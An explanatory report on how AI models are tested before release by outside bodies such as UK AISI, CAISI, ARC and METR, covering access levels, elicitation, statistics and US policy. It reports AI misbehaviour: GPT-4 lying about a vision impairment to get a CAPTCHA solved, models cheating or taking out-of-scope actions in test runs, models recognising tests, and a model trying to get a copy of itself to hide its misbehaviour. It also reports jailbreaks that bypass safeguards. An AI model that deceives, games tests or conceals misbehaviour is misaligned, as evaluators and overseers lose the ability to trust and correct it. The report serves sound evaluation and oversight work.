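# Pre-deployment testing of AI models with outside institutions: what it involves and what governance frameworks ask for

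## What is pre-deployment testing with outside institutions, and how did it begin?

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before the company or group that developed it releases it to the public or to customers. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but some also give the unreleased model to an outside tester, such as a government body, a specialist evaluator, a university or a civil-society group. Outside testing is new and mostly voluntary, and its terms were changing quickly in late 2026.

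An early case is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Before the release, OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, to test whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC still found the model ineffective at replicating on its own, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks. OpenAI acknowledged that this finding was limited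 because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems.

### Terms

Test results can differ depending on whether testers examine an AI model or an AI system. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a model as the component that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI. GPT-4, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system because it adds an interface, filters and tools. In October 2024 the US and British governments' AI institutes, known here as CAISI and UK AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. On multiple-choice questions about biology research, the model alone mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes beat them when CAISI gave it bioinformatics tools.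 These results appear in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that houses CAISI. One of GPT-4's testers got a similar effect by connecting the model to a literature search, a molecule search and a purchase checker. With these tools, the model found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

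Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets around them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which makes it possible to compare models. For example, CAISI tested the upgraded Sonnet on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, and the best comparison model solved 35%. That is a difference of one challenge, and NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

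Red-teaming is less uniform. OpenAI borrowed a definition of it as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually by people who adopt an attacker's mindset. Executive Order 14110 defines it in nearly the same way and lists discriminatory output among the flaws to look for. A red team can show that a failure is possible but usually not how often it would happen in ordinary use, so developers pair red-teaming with repeatable measurements.

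An audit checks whether the controls a developer describes exist and work. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Under the accord, a company's own safety staff run and repair the controls and an independent external auditor assesses them, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An auditor may examine records and procedures without testing the model.

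### What testers look for

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or could itself evade human control. Safeguards interfere with these tests because testers want to measure the model's full ability. For this reason, OpenAI focused much of its risk analysis on an early version of GPT-4 that showed the risks with few protections in place. Drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation.

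In safeguard tests, by contrast, the protections stay on and the tester tries to break them. CAISI attacked the upgraded Sonnet with publicly available jailbreaks and bypassed its safeguards in most cases. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and could also bypass them routinely. Neither result settles how dangerous the model was, because a broken safeguard matters little if the model has no dangerous capabilities, and developers may have other defences, such as monitoring accounts.

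Ordinary use of a model can produce harms such as hateful or abusive text, stereotypes, and bad advice to someone at risk of self-harm. OpenAI found that both the early and launch versions of GPT-4 reinforced social biases, and it built automated tests to measure how likely the model was to produce hate speech or self-harm advice. Testers have a harder time agreeing on a standard for these harms. NIST noted that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and that acceptable-use rules differ between places, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Safeguards can also cause harm, and OpenAI gave the example of a filter that allows a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but flags one with queer characters as unsafe. The company had designed and tested most of its protections in English, from a US-centred point of view, and expected errors elsewhere.

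### Who tests, and why before release

A developer's own staff can test continuously and with full access. OpenAI ran automated evaluations on successive versions of GPT-4 during training, and its staff attacked the launch version on 10 March 2023, just before release.

Outside testers recruited by a developer bring knowledge that its staff lack. From August 2022, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and fairness to test GPT-4, and it used their findings to retrain the model. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work, the Financial Times (2023) reported, and most of those it interviewed received about $100 an hour. OpenAI conceded that most of the testers it chose had higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced how they probed the model's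 politics and values. For GPT-4o in 2024, the company used more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*.

An independent tester sets its own questions and reaches its own conclusions. UK AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet on 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them developed privately, which makes it much less likely that those 32 were in the model's training data. Some testers are less independent than others. ARC ran its own experiments on GPT-4, but OpenAI counted ARC as part of its red-teaming effort and set the terms of access. Even a government body may depend on the developer's consent. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had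 tested the model's predecessor.

The most obvious reason for a company to bring in outside testers is expertise, some of which private firms can't get on their own. Judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is dangerously accurate, for example, may require classified information. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but it coordinates with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A good result is also more credible when it comes from an outside tester, because a developer has a commercial interest in how its own product performs.

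Outsiders want access early because their findings can still change the product. GPT-4's testers influenced its retraining. Ticong notes that government testers' attacks on early versions of Anthropic's safeguards led the company to change them. After release, users can find the same flaws that testers can. But early testers have an unfinished model and little time. ARC had to judge GPT-4 from versions that OpenAI never deployed, and the two governments' institutes called their Sonnet findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

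### From GPT-4 to January 2025

On 21 July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, the first of which is to "internal and external red-teaming". The companies promised to draw on independent experts and to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, models' use of tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. They also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations and to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who found weaknesses in released systems.

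Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than every model released by then, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They gave no outside body a right of access, and the companies chose their own experts. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules.

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and a generative-AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The red-teaming guidelines were mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that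 pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

One part of the order was compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to require developers of major AI systems to share information, including safety test results, with the Commerce Department. Enforcement started three months later, when companies still had no common standard for the tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). This part required only disclosure, so a developer could comply by doing all its testing in-house and handing over the results.

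Two days after the order, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that only the companies developing new AI models had so far tested their safety, and that this "must change". He overlooked ARC and the experts OpenAI had recruited, but he was right that governments had no established part in the work. In the UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and governments recognised their growing role in seeing that external evaluations take place. Ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the statement. China did not, though it had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks.

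The follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 drew more companies and produced more detailed commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and Samsung and Naver of South Korea. According to the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. The commitments covered frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced of their time. The signatories reaffirmed external red-teaming for severe threats, but they should consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments only "as appropriate", and should explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk. A signatory could therefore keep these promises without ever letting a government test its models.

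President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the White House reported in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation ended the order's reporting duty. According to Crowell & Moring, he ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 under which the government examines frontier models before public release.

### What the institutes are called

The British institute began at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute, set up to build the state's ability to test models and research their safety. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its security work has also covered the possibility that a model itself misbehaves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including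 a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research when each acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company.

The American body has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". By 12 October 2026 the news broadcaster CNA was using the third name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. "CAISI" here refers to the body in all three periods.

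The centre's mission changed with its name. The centre still evaluates models under voluntary agreements, but it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents US interests against what it regards as burdensome regulation abroad. The mission NIST published under the newest name does not include bias and discrimination, which the 2023 White House commitments listed for red-teaming.

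That name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law permits. The order gives the new term the same meaning that federal law gives to artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of the confusion. The order is not retroactive, so older documents keep the old term. The "commercial SI systems" that CAISI now writes of testing are the same kind of products that it called AI systems a few months before.

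## How does an outside test run, from access to report?

An outside test starts with an agreement about what to test and ends with a report to the developer, which the tester may or may not publish. Two tests from autumn 2024 are useful examples because CAISI and UK AISI described their methods at length. The first covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024, on Sonnet). The second covered o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, ahead of its release on 5 December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024, on o1). Both technical reports use the names the two bodies had then.

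### Agreeing the scope

The scope of an outside test depends first on its purpose. A tester who only confirms a result can rerun the developer's evaluation, while one who brings an independent method or expertise the developer lacks needs their own tasks. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, covers all three purposes.

Next, the tester has to decide exactly what it will measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint paper from ten governments' testing bodies, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to define the ability precisely and write down what the test leaves out before running anything. It also recommends preregistration, in which the tester documents and approves its experiments, and even a draft of the results section,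 before receiving the model. This makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

Test designs differ a lot in cost and in the strength of their evidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) identifies the relative assessment as the cheapest. In this design, the tester checks whether a new model scores below one that the developer already judged safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that an attacker needs to cause serious harm but may lack, such as laboratory technique for a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and the tester checks whether the model supplies it. In a threat simulation, the most thorough design, novices work through a harmless stand-in for a whole attack, some with the model and some without, and the tester compares how often each group succeeds.

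The two 2024 tests mainly compared each model with other models, with some comparisons to human experts. Both covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. Only the Sonnet test covered safeguards, and the institutes received a version of o1 without some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. Neither test covered bias, or whether a model would misbehave without being asked to.

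### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

After the parties agree on the scope, the developer gives the tester access to the model. The depth of that access limits every conclusion the tester can draw. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and the ability to train the model further. White-box access adds the rest, including activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and gradients (which show how changing the model's parameters would change its output).

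Black-box access varies widely, because a developer can also switch off safeguards or show testers the model's written reasoning. The table lists these cases separately.

| What the developer grants | What a tester can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, safeguards on | Particular failures exist in something close to the product | Whether a refusal hides an ability or the model lacks it |
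| Safeguards removed | How able the model is when it does not refuse, and how much the safeguards add | Whether better prompts would draw out more |
| Reasoning visible | Whether a poor score comes from refusal, confusion or real inability | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Further training by the tester | A firmer upper bound on ability, and some behaviours that prompts miss | Whether hidden behaviours survive the extra training |
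| Model internals | Signs of hidden abilities or deception that never reach the output | How to read those signs reliably |

Charnock and colleagues define access levels by combining access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing. The lowest level, AL1, gives testers at least 20 business days, the model's visible reasoning and a version of the model without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think this level suits minor updates. AL2, for releases that bring a large jump in ability, also lets testers train the model further and see its word probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own evaluations. AL3, for cases where the release decision depends on the result, adds access to the model's internals and the full internal reports.

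Even small pieces of information can change how a tester interprets a score. A tester who has seen the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can tell whether the model declined to answer because of an instruction or because it didn't know the answer. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation was useful, but METR could not check it.

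Practice in January 2026 was some way below AL3. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator using white-box methods on a closed commercial model, and the evidence that such methods uncover more comes from models whose developers published the weights. Developers object that deep access risks leaks, and the objection has some merit. A skilled tester can work out details of a model's architecture from its word probabilities, and a record of successful attacks on safeguards would help real attackers. Charnock and colleagues reply that testers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, with accounts that expire and logs of every action. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach". That seems right for further training and word probabilities, which companies have already granted separately. The case for white-box access to closed models is plausible,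 but nobody has publicly tried giving outside testers that access.

### Building the tasks

In 2024 the testers ran most of their cyber and software tasks on the model as an agent. Their program sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, turned its reply into a command, ran the command in a sealed virtual computer (a sandbox), and added the result to the next prompt. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. A sandbox needs care, particularly if it connects to the internet. In 2026, UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*).

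For cybersecurity, both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. These are easy to score because the model either finds the string or doesn't. UK AISI gave very little help, and a typical prompt was just an address and a request to find the flag there. Its experts rated the skill each task required on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state). Most of the 47 tasks were rated 1 (a technical person without security training) or 2 (an apprentice with one to three years' experience), and none were rated 5 or 6. The test could therefore show that a model was weak, but it would have had trouble measuring a very strong one.

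To check whether any of the tasks were in Sonnet's training data, UK AISI compared the model's scores on its 15 public challenges and its 32 private ones. Scores were slightly lower on the private set. That could be due to contamination, but with so few tasks it could as easily be chance.

For biology, CAISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research questions on topics such as DNA sequences and laboratory protocols. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong options, so for the o1 test CAISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions to make the model produce the answer itself. Scores generally fell, but some of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the key had 379. Multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate a model's ability, though strict marking of open answers can understate it.

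### Elicitation

A model may do badly on a test because it is weak or because the tester prompted it poorly. In 2024 the institutes first ran trial versions on a separate "development set" of tasks, read the logs by hand, and fixed prompts and environments before running the full set. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff adapted their agent to recover from such errors. Problems remained after the full run, so they went back to the development set and ran everything again.

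Bioinformatics tools sometimes helped Sonnet outperform human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but had no clear effect on its answers about molecular cloning. The human experts had tools when they set the baseline, so comparing them with the model without tools was unfair to the model. It was also unrealistic, because real users have tools.

UK AISI also used human probing to find out how far short a model fell, which a score of zero would not show. Sonnet failed an apprentice-level network task in all ten automated attempts. With guidance from an operator, it then found every device on the network and drew up a correct plan, but still could not carry it out.

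Tuning can also go too far if the tester adjusts prompts on the same questions used for the reported score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using separate questions for each stage, with a handful for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With a large question bank, the tuning share can be much smaller.

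### Scoring against a baseline

A score of 45% means little without a comparison. The institutes compared each new model with models that the public could already use, reasoning that a new model adds risk only to the extent that it can do what existing ones can't. They scored cyber tasks by "Pass@10", the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts, because an attacker who can tell whether a break-in worked can try again.

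| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, technical non-expert | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | CAISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
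| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning row, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the best human result. There are two figures for o1 because the institutes reported 46% in their summary and 36% in their detailed results.

The clearest difference was on the public cyber challenges, where o1 scored 45%. It solved every task that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography tasks. But the standard error was about 8 points on each side, so even this gap is not decisive. The UK figures are even less reliable. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on apprentice tasks in its own test and 46% a month later, as the reference model for o1. The first test had 14 such tasks and the second had 13, so Sonnet solved five tasks the first time and six the second.

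Comparing each model only with recent ones can also miss a large change that builds up in small steps, however much data the tests collect. Human baselines guard against this because they don't change from one model to the next. For biology, CAISI had scores from PhD-level experts, and both o1 and Sonnet scored below them on most question sets. For cybersecurity, it had only the time the first human team took to solve each challenge in competition, which is a rough guide to difficulty. Still, no model in either test solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes.

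A model tested in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did much better in UK AISI's pre-deployment cyber tests. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already moving fast. AppSec Adventures (2026), a security blog, gives the main figures in a summary with the same title. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, a level at which no model had solved any task before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated takeover of a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The tasks differ from those of 2024, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the change from failing apprentice-level tasks to finishing a 20-hour attack is too large for differences in test design alone to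 explain.

The older tests became less useful as models improved. By 2026 UK AISI was measuring the length of the cyber tasks that a model could complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take an expert. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend and began to exceed the limits of the test suite, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

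Someone also has to check that the scores are real. For o1, specialists from CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the runs and judged how realistic the tasks were. In testing Sonnet's safeguards, UK AISI used another model to mark the answers, then checked at least 80 marks by hand for each combination of model, question set and attack. Its hand marks matched the automatic marks more than 90% of the time in every case. Reading transcripts matters more now that models look for shortcuts. Five models used workarounds or forbidden actions in 7.8% (Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A tester who checked only whether the model found the flag could count some of those runs as skill.

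### What a clean result is worth

Safeguard tests and tests of misbehaviour often look for something rare, and the natural headline is that the tester saw no failures. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the model really fails on a share p of such requests, and each try is independent of the others, the chance of a clean run over n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing then solves

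(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. After 100 clean tries, the true rate could be as high as about 3% (2.95% without the approximation). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean tries, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. A model that fails on 1% of requests would still get through a 100-request test with no failures 37% of the time.

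Three per cent is a lot for a product with many users. Out of a million requests of this kind, such a model would answer up to 30,000 that it should refuse. Attackers also retry, and at a 3% failure rate someone who asks ten times has about a one in four chance of getting through. When UK AISI tested Sonnet, one previously known attack worked on most harmful requests at the first attempt and on more of them within five attempts.

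The rule also makes the tester's data look stronger than it is, because it assumes independent tries that resemble real use. A hundred rewordings of the same request are far from a hundred independent tries. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

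### Reporting, fixing and publishing

In both 2024 tests, the institutes gave the developer their initial findings before release, and the developer decided what to do with them. According to the disclaimers, the results did not indicate whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release", and a different version might behave differently.

Fixing and retesting work best on safeguards, because a developer can patch a filter in days, while a dangerous ability is part of the model itself. Charnock and colleagues describe a fuller arrangement in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes several versions of their safeguard filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. The testers could then attack successive versions instead of giving a single assessment at the end.

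Retesting also matters because developers keep changing the model. After its pre-deployment test of Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model). Testers can note that their report covers an earlier version, but only the developer knows how much the model changed between the version it gave them and the one it releases.

Publication was the last step, and it was uneven. NIST published its account of the Sonnet test on 19 November 2024, four weeks after release, so the first users had no outside findings to read. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the institutes' work on o1 but leaves out the results. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings from either model. Withholding some material is reasonable, because published questions can end up in training data and people can use published attacks. UK AISI's round-up of guidance from partner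 institutes summarises a piece in which Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods, with exceptions for hazardous material of this sort. That seems sensible, though the tester alone decides what counts as hazardous, and readers can't check its judgement.

### Too little time

Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In a week, a tester can run its existing tools but usually can't design new tasks, rebuild an agent that works poorly with the model, or rerun failed tests. UK AISI wrote that it lacked the time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities, and faults in o1's tool calling had used up part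 of its testing time.

Developers answer that a longer window takes staff time and delays the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the tester ends up studying an outdated version. Deeper access can partly make up for a short window, because word probabilities let a tester get a precise estimate from fewer samples. France's institute recommends first working out which results would change a decision, then testing for those. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves computing power by stopping a measurement once the estimate is stable.

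All of this helps a tester who has a good set of tasks. It does little when a model can do something new that nobody has built a task for, which is when early warning would be most useful. In 2024, both institutes planned further tests after release, but by then the public has the model too. The published windows may also understate what testers get, since Charnock and colleagues worked only from public information.

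### Weak elicitation

Testers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or they tested it poorly. The institutes noted in 2024 that they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so an attacker with more money might get better results from the same model.

It is hard to say how much more a model could do with a higher limit, and the evidence has shifted. CAISI allowed Sonnet 100 messages per cyber challenge. Cutting the limit to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, which CAISI took as a sign that going beyond 100 would have only a modest effect. That was a reasonable reading for Sonnet, but o1 kept solving more challenges with more messages after the other models had levelled off. In 2026 UK AISI reported that raising the limits on computing power changes AI agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve,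 and even how fast the field seems to be advancing. A limit that barely affects the results of one generation of models can therefore hide much of what the next can do.

One remedy is to report the score at several budgets, so that readers can see whether it is still rising as the budget grows. Further training gives a firmer upper bound, where the developer allows it. However, a score that took weeks of expert tuning may be a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get, so a test of how well a model serves customers should resemble customers' use. For weapons or cyberattacks, the relevant user may be patient and well funded, so the higher score is the right one to plan around.

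### Models that recognise a test

Some models now reason in writing about whether they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, that behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, found such reasoning in 16% of samples when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, compared with 43% for an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast.

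The drop could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol notices tests less often, or that it notices them as often but writes about it less. The International Network warns that a model can be aware of a test without saying so, and that nobody yet has a good way to measure this unstated awareness. In 2025, Apollo raised a similar doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of the evaluation.

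METR (2026), which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, would be more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It bases this partly on incidents that OpenAI reported, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. On this view, no ordinary test result could reassure anyone, because good behaviour may be an even worse sign than bad behaviour. METR accepts this, and writes that whether models are only getting better at evading monitoring is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm".

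Test awareness mainly undermines tests of what a model tends to do, and low ability scores if the model might hold back on purpose. A model that solves a hard cyber challenge has shown that it can, whether or not it suspects a test. Testers can make tasks more realistic, report every sign of awareness alongside the score, and read the model's reasoning where they have access to it. Testers with white-box access could also probe the model's internals, which might catch what the written reasoning leaves out. METR's approach to the problem is deep access to the developer's internal systems, including its monitoring of how the model behaves when staff use it day to day. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began embedding outside assessors in their companies with access closer to this.

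## How do governments test models before release?

Governments test unreleased models mainly by agreement with the companies that make them. In the United States, CAISI has agreements with individual developers, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate framework for models with strong cyber abilities. UK AISI also depends on each developer's consent.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, a few months before it tested Sonnet and o1. It has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

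Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do research with the company. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists purposes including sharing information, encouraging companies to improve their products voluntarily, and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. The last purpose goes beyond safety, because a developer that hands over an unreleased model also shows the government how advanced American AI is.

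By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. That figure appears to include evaluations done after release, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI saw early enough to affect a launch.

Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can join evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

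CAISI also helps to build new tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the centre. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could yield a useful material or a harmful one. The benchmark is meant to show how much a novice would gain from a model's answers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models learn tests that are widely shared. Scale therefore kept the questions from the models before testing.

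The centre is small for this job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

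Two developments reported in the autumn bear on CAISI's independence. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but the end of publication is the more concrete loss. Outsiders can't assess a result that goes only to the developer and the White House, as they could with the Sonnet results.

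### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, following alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had held back from public release. Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. Section 3 covers testing, but only for "advanced cyber capabilities", so it leaves out biological weapons, bias and models that misbehave unprompted. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following sequence.

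1. Within 60 days, three departments build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They are the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department under its newer name) and Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.
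2. The same process fixes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would count.
4. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.
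5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might need such tools.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the public may get it later. The framework's wording is "up to" 30 days, so a company could offer three and still comply. The full period would give testers about 21 working days, roughly the minimum in the EU's code of practice.

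Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Even if the NSA found that a model was the most capable hacking tool it had ever measured, this section would give it no power to stop the launch. The agency would have to persuade the company or act under another law.

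The two American arrangements overlap, and a company may be part of both.

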